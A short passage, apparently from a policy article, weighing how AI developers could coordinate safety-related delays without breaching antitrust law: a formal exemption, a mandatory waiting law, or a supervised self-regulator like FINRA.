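An antitrust exemption would help, but it could also protect agreements that had little to do with safety, such as a shared delay that kept prices high. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that required every developer to wait would avoid the antitrust problem because the companies would not have to agree on anything. A supervised self-regulator would also avoid it. According to Thomas, FINRA can coordinate standards among thousands of rivals without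 exposing them to antitrust suits because Congress gave it that role.
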